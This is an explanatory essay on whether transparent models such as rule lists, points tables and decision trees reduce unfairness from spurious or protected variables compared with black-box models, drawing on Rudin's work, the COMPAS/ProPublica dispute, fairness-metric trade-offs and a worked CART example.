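# Transparent and black-box models in high-stakes decisions: does a readable model reduce unfairness from spurious variables?

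## Transparent models, black boxes and the variables in dispute

Banks use statistical models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan. Courts in parts of the United States use them to estimate the risk that the police will arrest a defendant again. Hospitals use them to choose whom to test, and welfare offices to choose which claimants to investigate. Some of these models are short enough to fit on an index card, while others contain millions of numbers or belong to a company that keeps them secret. If everyone can read the rule by which a bank refuses a loan or an office flags a claimant, gender or race seems less likely to decide the outcome, because somebody would notice. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what one means by a readable model, by a variable that should not count, and by fair.

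### From a table of past cases to a model

A training algorithm builds a model of this kind from a table of past cases. Each row is one case, such as a loan that a bank made five years ago. The columns, or variables, hold what the bank knew at the time, such as income, age, debts and postcode. One more column, the label, records the outcome, here whether the borrower defaulted. The algorithm searches among models of a chosen form for one whose predictions closely match the labels. The bank then uses that model to predict the outcome for new applicants.

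Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines the search for a readable model as minimising the sum of the share of past cases the model gets wrong and a constant λ times the model's size. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The sum doesn't account for why a variable predicts the label or whether the law permits its use. An analyst can add such conditions but must first think of them.

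The simplest transparent models are decision trees and rule lists. A decision tree is a branching series of questions (is income below 20,000? if so, has the applicant missed a payment?) in which every path ends in a prediction. CART, an algorithm from 1984, grows such a tree by choosing the best single split at each step. A rule list is a tree with only one long branch. A person reads down a column of if-then lines and stops at the first that fits. Rudin's example, built from arrest records in Broward County, Florida, predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

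*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table of points that doctors can add up to screen for sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing stops during sleep. A patient gets 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, 2 more if it is at least 40, and −6 for being female. Anyone with more than 1 point screens positive. A man of 65 with no other risk factor has 4 points and screens positive, while a woman of the same age has −2 and does not. She would screen positive only if she also had high blood pressure or a body mass index of at least 40.

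Both the rule list and the points table visibly use gender. Being readable and not using gender are separate properties, and much of the dispute is about how often models have both.

An additive model generalises the points table. Its prediction is a sum, β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, with one curve f for each variable x, so a person can plot every curve and see what age, for example, contributes. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a modern version that builds the curves from many very small trees and can include a few terms for pairs of variables.

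Three other types of model are not readable. A random forest averages several hundred trees, each grown on a random sample of the rows. Boosted trees are built in sequence, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A neural network passes the variables through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step between layers, and may contain hundreds to billions of weights.

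The line between transparent and black-box models is blurry. Rudin notes that older tree-growing methods might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. Nobody can hold 200 conditions in mind. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) separates models that a person can work through from start to finish, such as a small tree, from models that a person can inspect piece by piece, such as an EBM. It also counts as interpretable some methods where only the procedure is clear, such as predicting from the most similar past cases. In the sense that matters for fairness, a transparent model is one whose whole calculation a person can read and follow. That includes a short tree but not one with 200 conditions, even if a textbook calls both transparent.

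### Complicated, secret, or merely explained

A model is called a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner refuses to show it. Rudin uses COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending, as an example of a model that is a black box only because it is secret. Its documentation suggests that people could read the formula quite easily if the company published it. Publishing a random forest would do little to make it understandable, since a person who downloads all 500 trees still cannot usefully say how the forest treats women.

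People often explain a complicated model with a post hoc explanation, a second, simpler model fitted to the black box's predictions after training. Rudin objects that such an explanation cannot be fully right, since an exact one would make the original model unnecessary, and that one which agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. An explanation can also match the predictions while misdescribing how the black box computes them. Suppose a black box predicts arrest from age and criminal history and has no race column. Both variables correlate with race in American data, so the explanation "high risk because Black" might match its predictions fairly well even though race is not an input. An explanation can also leave out race when the model does use it. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) cites several papers on how people can manipulate explanations to misrepresent the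 underlying model.

In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) distinguish predictive accuracy, which is how well a model fits the world, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well a description of the model fits the model. Transparent models do well on descriptive accuracy because the model is its own description. Whether transparency reduces their predictive accuracy is contested.

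### Five situations of a variable

The claim that a simple model "drops gender because gender doesn't matter" could describe any of several situations, and removing the variable has a different effect in each. Gender, race and nationality are protected attributes, which means the law restricts unequal treatment based on them, but this legal status does not affect the statistics.

A variable can be unrelated to the outcome. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, call a variable irrelevant if learning its value never changes the probability of the label, whatever else one already knows. A column of coin tosses added to a loan table is an example. The last condition matters because a variable may be informative only in combination with another. In one of their constructed cases, the label is 1 when exactly one of two yes/no variables is 1.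 Neither variable helps predict the label on its own, but together they determine it, so checking variables one at a time cannot establish that any of them is irrelevant.

A variable can also be informative but redundant. If men and women in a loan table default at different rates only because their incomes differ, gender predicts default on its own but adds nothing once income is known. Without income in the table, gender becomes useful again. John and colleagues call such a variable "weakly relevant", and call a variable "strongly relevant" only if removing it always loses information. The term "non-diagnostic" can cover both the coin tosses and the redundant gender column, and arguments go wrong when they switch between these meanings.

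Real loan data can come close to this kind of redundancy. In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022), researchers trained readable models (a tree and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability) and black boxes (a random forest and a neural network) on loan data that included gender. The machine-learning models all used gender, because shuffling that column changed how well they ranked applicants. But when the researchers removed the column and retrained every model, no performance measure changed by more than six percentage points. A change of that size isn't negligible, but the result fits the idea that most of what gender contributed was available from other columns.

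A spurious variable is harder to catch. It predicts the label, but only because of how the data arose. Rudin describes a neural network for medical X-rays that had picked up the word "portable" on the images. The word identifies the type of X-ray machine and has nothing to do with the patient's body. It could still improve predictions as long as the hospital kept using its machines the same way, and a test on more images from that hospital would show that it helped.

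Labels can produce the same effect. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that Black and white Americans who commit the same offence face different chances of arrest, particularly for minor drug crimes. A model that predicts arrests will therefore overstate the risk that minority defendants offend. A spurious variable is relevant by the 1994 definitions, perhaps strongly so, because those definitions refer to the recorded label. An algorithm that discards only variables with no predictive value would not discard it.

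Some protected attributes do help predict the outcome. Corbett-Davies and Goel's main example is violent crime, where women usually pose a lower risk than men with similar records. A score that ignores gender overestimates women's risk and may encourage judges to be needlessly harsh with them, which is why Wisconsin, among others, turned to gender-specific tools. Car insurers have charged men more for a similar reason. In a later, expanded version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) add diabetes screening, where some researchers argue that including race makes risk estimates more precise and more equitable. Removing the attribute in such cases harms someone, sometimes the group it was meant to protect.

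Finally, a permitted variable can act as a proxy for a protected attribute that the table omits. The standard American example is the ZIP code. Stanford MSE 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text, calls the idea that a model without a race column cannot discriminate by race a "folk theory". In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) mention the limiting case, where no two people from different groups share the same values in the other columns, so those columns reveal group membership completely.

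These situations overlap. Neighbourhood may predict default, stand in for race, and owe some of its predictive power to decades of refused loans. Reading a model shows you which variables are in it, but not why they predict the outcome. Anyone can see that the sleep apnea table gives women −6 points, but not whether this is because fewer women have the condition or because doctors have sent fewer women for the test.

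### Measuring unfairness with two small tables

American law has two main concepts of discrimination. Unequal treatment means that the decision depends on the protected attribute itself, so two people who are otherwise identical get different answers. The sleep apnea table is an explicit example. Unequal impact means that a rule disadvantages one group more than others, whatever its wording. The leading case is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which shut out most of its Black employees, and the Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with doing the job. The company's motive didn't matter. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that the disparity would have been legal if the diploma had been necessary for the work.

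Further measures come from counting right and wrong predictions. For example, a lender might flag risky applicants in two groups of 100, where 40 applicants in group A and 20 in group B would default.

| Group A | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would default | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Would repay | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

| Group B | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
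| Would default | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Would repay | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The lender flags 60% of group A and 20% of group B, so the impact is unequal. These counts are not enough to determine whether the treatment is also unequal. That requires the rule itself, or a way to run it on matched pairs of applicants.

The false positive rate is the share wrongly flagged among people who would repay. It is 40% in group A (24 out of 60) and 10% in group B (8 out of 80). The false negative rate, the share of defaulters whom the lender misses, is lower in group A, at 10% compared with 40% in group B. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who would have repaid. It is 40% in both groups (24 out of 60 in A and 8 out of 20 in B). The flag is also calibrated, meaning that people with the same score default equally often whatever their group. In both groups, flagged applicants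 default 60% of the time and unflagged applicants 10% of the time.

The lender could be called unfair because a reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. The lender can answer that a flag means the same thing for everyone.

Suppose the lender agrees to match group B's error rates to group A's. It must then flag 18 of group B's 20 defaulters and 32 of its 80 good borrowers. Only 18 of those 50 flagged people, or 36%, would default, compared with 60% of those flagged in group A. A flag now indicates a different risk of default in each group, so a loan officer who knows this has a reason to treat flagged applicants differently by group.

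No cleverer adjustment escapes the problem. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives the identity that ties the quantities together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's outcome rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, or one minus the false discovery rate. For group A, the identity gives an FPR of 2/3 × 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.4, as in the table. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different p, their false positive rates must differ. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants reoffended, against 39% of white defendants. If PPV and FNR were equal for both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would be about 1.6 times that for white defendants.

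Kleinberg and colleagues prove a companion result for scores with any number of levels. Calibration within each group, equal average scores among people who have the outcome, and equal average scores among people who do not can all hold only if the groups have the same outcome rate or prediction is perfect. Even meeting all three approximately requires being close to one of those special cases. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so it constrains a three-line rule list, a neural network and a human judge alike. Making a model readable does not remove this constraint, though it may let people see which kind of equality the model gives up.

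Meeting one of the standards is also weak evidence that a model is fair. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignores their income and credit history. Because the model has only one variable, it is about as transparent as a model can be. As long as the groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to turn away creditworthy minority applicants who live in riskier areas.

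### Where the positions part

Rudin and colleagues argue that high-stakes decisions call for transparent models wherever possible, because bias is much easier to detect in them and because, in their view, there is no evidence that they are generally less accurate. A stronger claim, common outside the technical literature, is that a simple model will tend to leave out gender and race without anyone removing them. Critics answer that restricting a model's form can lower its accuracy, as Murdoch and colleagues warn for complex data, and that crude distinctions can do the most harm to people who are already badly off. Others think the model's form matters little because bias enters through labels and proxies, and Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer the most accurate estimate of risk, using protected attributes where they help. Much of this can be tested, including whether tree-growing algorithms really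 discard uninformative variables, how much accuracy a readable model loses on real data, and who is affected by its errors. Studies can also test whether people reading a model notice a visible unfair variable and remove it.

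## The case for transparent models, and the dispute over predicting reoffending

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case for transparent models. Most of her argument is about what goes wrong when courts and hospitals use black-box models, and fairness is only one part of it. Her main example is COMPAS.

### How black boxes fail in use

A post hoc explanation can be accurate and still leave out most of what a person would want to know. Rudin's example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected a neural network's answer. For one photograph, the maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. They show which pixels mattered but not how the network got from those pixels to a label. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which can make a network look more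 sensible than it is.

Judges also have trouble combining a secret score with information that isn't in the database. COMPAS takes no account of how serious the current charge is, so the judge has to weigh that separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) describes a defendant in Broward County who faced a kidnapping charge, had no earlier offences and got a score of 1, the lowest possible. With a points table, a judge could see how much each prior offence adds and place the kidnapping charge on the same scale, rather than guess how to combine it with the score.

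Typing errors are more likely in long questionnaires. Rudin says that a COMPAS score uses more than 130 entries and supposes that staff get 1% of them wrong. If the errors are independent, all 130 entries would be right on about 27% of questionnaires (0.99^130), and the other 73% would contain at least one error, which is more than the one in two that Rudin claims. Rudin, Wang and Coker write that a 1% rate could put several wrong entries on almost every questionnaire. That is too strong, since only 37% would have two or more.

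The weak part of the calculation is its figure of 130 entries. Northpointe, the company that owns COMPAS and now trades as equivant, objects in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items on its questionnaire measure what help a defendant needs and do not enter the risk score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, accept that the score for violent reoffending uses at most 26 of them. With 26 entries, the chance of at least one error falls to 23%, still well above the 3% for a rule that uses only age, sex and the number of prior offences.

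Rudin and colleagues describe how a parole board refused to release a prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, because such an error had led to a miscalculated COMPAS score. Rodríguez noticed the wrong entry only afterwards, and could not get the decision changed because he had no way to show that the entry had affected the score. This is a strong argument for publishing the formula, although publishing it does not prevent data-entry errors. In California, someone entered a defendant's criminal history incorrectly into a very simple scoring system. The defendant was released before trial and murdered a bystander.

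### Two proposals for lawmakers

Rudin thinks black boxes remain in use partly because they make money. A company cannot charge much for a three-line model that a judge could memorise, and it faces no consequences when a mistyped entry keeps someone in prison. Rudin argues that European data protection law does not solve the problem, because it requires only an explanation, and it is unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate.

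Rudin proposes two possible rules. The stronger one would forbid organisations to use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a transparent model performs equally well. Developers could receive a lump sum instead of licence fees, then release the model to the public. Rudin concedes that a ban applied too broadly could drive companies out of fields where they might do some good. The weaker rule would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate transparent methods are on the same task.

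Neither rule includes a fairness requirement. A lender could satisfy the ban with a transparent model that is as accurate overall as the black box but less accurate for one group. The reporting rule could easily be extended to require error rates for each group as well as the overall figure. The ban would also do little unless equally accurate transparent models are common. Rudin expects that they are, because many different models often fit the same data about equally well.

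### What ProPublica counted in Broward County

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) dates from the 1990s. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, defendants answer its 137 questions after arrest. The questions include whether their parents ever went to prison and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The software produces scores from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Experts designed the formula without a training algorithm.

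In 2016 the non-profit news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of the score and described its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Reporters obtained scores for 18,610 people through a public records request to the Broward County sheriff. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They had two full years of records for 7,214 people. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

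| | All defendants | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 7,214 | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 45% | 51% | 39% |
| Correct predictions | 65% | 64% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 32% | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 37% | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 61% | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Northpointe rejected the charge of bias, and equivant's *Response to ProPublica* maintains that the scores are equally accurate for both groups. The table supports both descriptions. Chouldechova's identity implies that if a score means roughly the same thing for two groups with different rearrest rates, its false positive rates will usually differ between them.

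The data contain a mistake that affects some of these rows. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's file includes too many reoffenders because of how the reporters assembled it, and that the two-year reoffending rate should be 36.2% instead of 45.1%. The correction also changes the share of flagged people who reoffend. It barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only from non-reoffenders and the second only from reoffenders. Many researchers have used the file as a standard test for fairness methods. Bao, Zhou and colleagues criticise this practice in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) because it strips the data of their context.

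Northpointe's main objection was that the gap in error rates merely reflects the different rates of reoffending. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers with a logistic regression that predicts whether a defendant gets a medium or high score, controlling for age, sex, prior offences and whether the person went on to reoffend. With these factors held equal, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get the higher score.

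ProPublica also answers that a medium or high score multiplies the odds of reoffending by 2.23 for white defendants but by only 1.61 for Black defendants. These ratios show that the score separates reoffenders from others less well among Black defendants. The reporters conclude from them that a white defendant with such a score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. In their own counts, however, 59% of white defendants with such scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants.

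### What the regression got wrong about age

ProPublica's regression is a post hoc explanation of a secret formula, and Rudin and colleagues argue that it misrepresents age. The regression sorts defendants into three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) and treats everyone within a band as the same age. In their 2018 preprint, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker instead claimed that ProPublica assumed a straight-line effect of age. The published article corrects this claim to describe the three bands.

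To find out how COMPAS uses age, Rudin and colleagues looked at people with no criminal record before their current arrest, because almost nothing else should affect their scores. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the score as a weighted sum in which only age and age at first arrest can lower the result. If that were the whole formula, these people would have the lowest scores for their age, and those scores would fall in a straight line as age increased. The actual decline slows with age. Each extra year lowers the raw score for general reoffending by 0.056 points up to about age 33, by 0.033 from there to about 50, and by 0.021 after that. The slowdown is sharper for violent reoffending, where a year counts about eight times as much before 22 as after 48.

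Age alone lowers the general score by nearly 0.9 points between 25 and 45, a range that falls within one of ProPublica's age bands. The median age in the data was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. If Black defendants are mostly at the younger end of a band, they will have higher scores than white defendants in the same band with the same record, and the difference will appear in the regression as an effect of race.

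Rudin and colleagues next subtracted their age curve from every score and tried to predict what was left, both with and without race as a variable. Including race improved the predictions very little; with boosted trees, the typical error on the general score fell from 0.521 points to 0.506. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

This seriously weakens ProPublica's regression, but it does not clear COMPAS of racial bias. Adding race reduced the error by 2–3% in all eight comparisons that Rudin and colleagues ran. They could also explain only a limited part of what remained after accounting for age, and they had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, which are the most likely proxies for race. Northpointe could have settled the matter by publishing the formula. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel (2016),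 in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also conclude that ProPublica failed to show racial bias in COMPAS, which is a weaker claim than saying there is none.

The error rates in the table do not depend on any assumption about age, but Rudin and colleagues think the rates prove little. They argue that ProPublica, by adjusting for age and criminal history, implied that a score built only on those two things would be acceptable, and that such a score also produces a racial gap.

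### A one-line rule and a three-line list

Their demonstration uses a very simple rule that predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. Its false positive rate is about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate is about 10 points higher for white defendants. The article's abstract says this rule is as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, but the body says COMPAS seems more unfair. The gaps for COMPAS are 21 and 20 points, which supports the body's claim and means that age alone produces about half the disparity. Rudin and colleagues add, citing earlier work, that a simple model using both age and prior offences is just as unfair as COMPAS.

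A readable rule that doesn't use race as an input still wrongly flags Black defendants more often. Because people can read the rule, they can more easily find the reason, which is that it uses age and Black defendants in these data are younger. They can then argue about whether a court should use age at all, which Rudin and colleagues think is much easier with a one-line rule than with a secret one.

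Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is the Broward County rule list introduced earlier. It comes from an algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists).

| Line | Defendant | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man aged 18 to 20 | Arrest within two years |
| 2 | Aged 21 to 23, with two or three prior offences | Arrest within two years |
| 3 | More than three prior offences | Arrest within two years |
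| 4 | Anyone else | No arrest |

CORELS minimises Rudin's sum of error and model size, where size is the number of rules. Checking every possible rule list would take too long, so the algorithm uses mathematical bounds to discard most of them without checking them. On the Broward data, it can prove in under a minute that no rule list has a lower sum than the one it found.

Rudin describes the list as equally accurate as COMPAS, with similar true and false positive rates, but gives no figures for the comparison. If the list does match COMPAS, ProPublica's counts suggest that about 65% of its predictions would be correct, with a false positive rate near 32% and a false negative rate near 37%. That is only slightly more accurate than predicting "no arrest" for every defendant, which would be right 64% of the time at the corrected reoffending rate of 36.2% but would miss every reoffender.

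The first rule in the list applies only to men. Rudin's comparison with COMPAS gives gender as an "optional" input, and the article's text describes the list as using only age and past crimes, although the printed list also uses sex. Among 20-year-olds, the list predicts arrest for a man with no prior offences but not for a woman with three. This is plainly unequal treatment, and it comes from a model optimised for simplicity. CORELS penalises each extra rule, so adding "man" to an existing rule carries no penalty, and sex stays in if it reduces the error at all.

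Rudin doesn't print a list without sex, so no figures show that one would do as well or support the word "optional". The nearest evidence is in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, where Dressel and Farid (2018) found that a linear model with only two variables, age and the number of previous convictions, is nearly as accurate as COMPAS. That is a different type of model, but the result suggests that a readable model can leave out sex and lose little overall accuracy.

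Deleting "man" from the first line might still harm women. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with a high COMPAS score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with a high score. Northpointe offers a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use. Without "man", the first line would also flag every woman aged 18 to 20, including those with clean records. If young women reoffend less than young men, as women in these data generally do, those flags would be wrong more often for young women than for young men.

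Rudin, Wang and Coker do not recommend that courts use the list. In their reply to critics, they print it with slightly different ages, 19 to 20 and 21 to 22, and say its merit is that people can see what it computes and criticise it. They are right on that narrower claim, since anyone who reads the first line can see the problem with it.

### Amateurs, readable models and black boxes

Dressel and Farid are better known for comparing COMPAS with untrained people. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes how they recruited 400 participants online, showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from the Broward data, and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. Criminal Legal News reports 67% for the participants, which is the accuracy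 of their pooled votes. Dressel and Farid conclude that COMPAS is neither more accurate nor fairer than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.

equivant objected that the study had no independent sample on which to check its results, along with its complaint about the 137 items. Later work also makes the human result look less general. Wang, Han and colleagues, whose own study comes next, cite research by Skeem and others in which algorithms beat people on three datasets, by an especially wide margin when there were many risk factors to consider. The finding about the two-variable model does not depend on how good people are, and it matters more for the choice between simple and complicated models.

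The most thorough comparison is *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020), by Wang, Han and colleagues, including Rudin. They used data on 1,954 defendants from Broward County and a much larger set of court records from Kentucky, covering 2009 to 2018. In each place they predicted six kinds of reoffending (general, violent, drug, property, felony and misdemeanour) over six months and over two years, for a total of 12 prediction problems. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender.

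In Broward, 45.5% of the defendants reoffended within two years and 21.0% did so violently, compared with 20.4% and 3.4% in Kentucky. Part of the difference arises because the Broward figures include any new charge, while the Kentucky figures include only charges that led to a conviction.

The black boxes did not do significantly better than the readable models on any of the 12 problems. The readable models included explainable boosting machines and short tables of whole-number points found by an algorithm called RiskSLIM. They generally beat both COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a published points score from the foundation Arnold Ventures. Wang and colleagues count logistic regressions with many terms as black boxes, along with random forests and boosted trees, so the label makes the result sound a little stronger than it is. But the random forests and boosted trees had no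 consistent advantage over the linear models either.

Models trained in one place tended to do worse in the other. A court therefore needs a model built on local data and has to update it periodically, which is easier when its staff can see how the model works. Northpointe, however, sells much the same score across several states.

Wang and colleagues tested fairness by checking whether each score was calibrated and whether it ranked people about as well in one group as in another. For general reoffending over two years in Kentucky, an explainable boosting machine and a RiskSLIM table approximately met both standards for Black and white defendants and for men and women. The PSA was miscalibrated at higher scores. Results were less consistent for people the records list only as "Other".

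These results support the use of readable models, but they don't resolve ProPublica's complaint about unequal false positive rates. Wang and colleagues did not use measures that need a yes-or-no prediction, including the false positive rate, because courts receive scores. Calibration is close to the standard Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. If a court released everyone below some score, the gap in false positive rates could well return because rearrest rates differ between the groups. Wang and colleagues also report that existing methods for enforcing fairness generally transform the data or the model in ways people cannot follow, so these methods work badly with readable models. Correcting an unfair gap may therefore require giving up some of the readability that helped people find it.

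### Open formulas and simple formulas

The *Harvard Data Science Review* published six replies to Rudin, Wang and Coker. Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, writing for Northpointe, said that the formula in the practitioner's guide was an informal description and that the mathematical transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues answered that the guide prints an equation, and that if they had misread it, judges and reporters could too. They took the reply as a sign that COMPAS treats age in the nonlinear way they had inferred.

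Northpointe also said that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables and scoring. Defendants don't have that access. Eric Loomis challenged the use of a COMPAS score in a Wisconsin case, and in 2016 the state's Supreme Court rejected the claim because the score was only advisory. The court required reports containing a score to warn that the company treats the weighting of factors as secret. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, points out in another reply that the judge is supposed to decide how much weight the score deserves but understands it no better than the defence does.

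Northpointe's most interesting objection was that Rudin and colleagues fail to distinguish between the complexity of a method, the complexity of a model, interpretability and secrecy. For example, finding the best rule list takes a complicated search. Rudin and colleagues reply that only the finished model has to be simple, which seems right, since a defendant has to understand the three lines, not the search that found them. But the objection has some force against their use of COMPAS as an example. Northpointe describes the score as an ordinary logistic regression on a small set of transformed variables, which fits Rudin's own view that only secrecy makes it a black box. If so, the case against COMPAS is mostly about its secrecy.

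The criminologist Shawn Bushway worried that scores based on age and criminal record give people no credit for things they can change, such as taking part in a programme for released prisoners. Rudin and colleagues agree, and say they never wanted decisions to rest on age and record alone. Reliable data on such programmes are scarce, so they would let judges adjust for participation, which judges can do more sensibly if they know what the score already includes.

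Chouldechova (2020), in *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, accepts that transparency is fundamentally important but thinks a simple public formula doesn't provide enough of it. The algorithm informs a judge's decision, and no equation describes how the judge combines the risk of reoffending with other considerations. Someone could therefore know the formula and still not know why one defendant was released and another jailed.

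Chouldechova also argues that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to detect in a simple model than in a black box. She cites investigations of a health insurance algorithm and of face-analysis software in which simple statistics on outcomes were enough to reveal the problem. Rudin and colleagues disagree, and ask whether ProPublica would have written its article if everyone had known that COMPAS was a simple function of age and criminal history.

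The Broward case supports each side in part. ProPublica found the gap in false positive rates without the formula, using each defendant's score, arrests and race, and the formula alone could not have revealed it. But because the formula was secret, it was harder to establish whether the gap came from age, criminal history or questions about jobs and friends. Publishing a model helps people explain such a gap, but doesn't make it easier to find one if the office withholds its outcome data.

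### Court scores after the dispute

By March 2020, according to Rudin and colleagues, Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent. They called this a big change because the company had earlier gone to court to protect the same formula as a trade secret. A patent would let outsiders read the formula while the company kept the right to charge for its use. The 2022 revision of the study by Wang and colleagues lists Florida, Michigan, Wisconsin, Wyoming and New Mexico among the places that use COMPAS.

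Courts elsewhere had already adopted published scores. According to the same list, New Jersey, Arizona, Kentucky, Chicago and Houston use the PSA, whose inputs and points are public. Some opponents want courts to abandon published scores too. Wang and colleagues cite the Pretrial Justice Institute, an American campaign group, among the critics who argue that any score built on arrest records, whatever its form, will worsen racial disparities.

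A disparity can arise from how judges use a score as well as from its formula. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson found that using the PSA in Kentucky seemed to widen the gap in pretrial release between Black and white defendants. Within any one county, release increased by similar amounts for both groups. But judges in different counties applied the score differently, and white defendants gained more across the state.

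## Whether decision trees leave out irrelevant variables

Sex stayed in Rudin's rule list because the word "man" added nothing to the penalty for size. An ordinary decision tree seems to offer better protection. The algorithm that builds it splits on a variable only where doing so improves the fit to past cases, and later removes splits that improve the fit too little. If gender or race carries no information about who defaults, the finished tree should not split on it. If it does, a loan officer, a regulator or a refused applicant can see the split in the printed tree and object. A neural network normally gives every input some weight, and it is hard to see how much each one matters.

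On some data, decision trees leave out irrelevant variables. How often they do so depends on how the algorithm chooses its splits.

### How CART grows and prunes a tree

CART begins with all the past cases in a single group, or node. It measures how mixed the node's labels are with Gini impurity, which for a yes/no label is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the share of cases with the outcome. This is the chance that two cases drawn at random have different labels, if the first is put back before the second is drawn. It is 0 if everyone in the node repaid and reaches its maximum of 0.5 if half defaulted.

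CART then tries every way of dividing the node in two. For a numerical variable such as age, it tries every threshold, and for a categorical variable such as postcode, it tries every way of sorting the categories into two groups. Raff, Sylvester and Mills (2018), in *Fair Forests*, define the gain of a split as the impurity of the node minus the average impurity of the new nodes, weighted by their size. CART makes the split with the largest gain, then repeats the search in each new node without revisiting earlier splits. A branch ends when all its cases have the same label, or when the node is smaller than the minimum size the analyst set.

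With yes/no labels, the gain simplifies to

gain = 2w(1 − w)(r₁ − r₂)²

where w is the share of the node's cases that go into one branch, and r₁ and r₂ are the default rates in the two branches. All that counts is how far apart the default rates are and how evenly the split divides the cases.

A tree grown this way follows its training data too closely, so CART prunes it. It searches all the smaller trees that cutting branches can produce for the one that minimises error + α × number of leaves, where a leaf is an end point of the tree and α is the penalty per leaf. Rudin minimises nearly the same sum, but with rules instead of leaves. To set α, the analyst usually divides the data into ten parts, grows trees on nine of them, measures the error on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing.

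### Late payments and gender

Suppose a bank has records of 50 men and 50 women, of whom 40 defaulted. It also knows who had paid earlier bills late.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Paid late, then defaulted | 21 | 9 |
| Paid late, then repaid | 14 | 6 |
| Paid on time, then defaulted | 3 | 7 |
| Paid on time, then repaid | 12 | 28 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |

Among both men and women, late payers default 60% of the time and everyone else defaults 20% of the time. Men default more often overall (48% compared with 32%), but only because more of them pay late.

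The impurity of the whole group is 1 − 0.4² − 0.6² = 0.48. Splitting on late payment has a gain of 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.08, while splitting on gender has a gain of 0.5 × (0.48 − 0.32)² = 0.0128, so CART splits on late payment. In each new node, men and women default at the same rate, so the gain from gender is now zero. Pruning keeps the late-payment split at any penalty below 0.10 per leaf, because the split cuts wrong predictions from 40 to 30.

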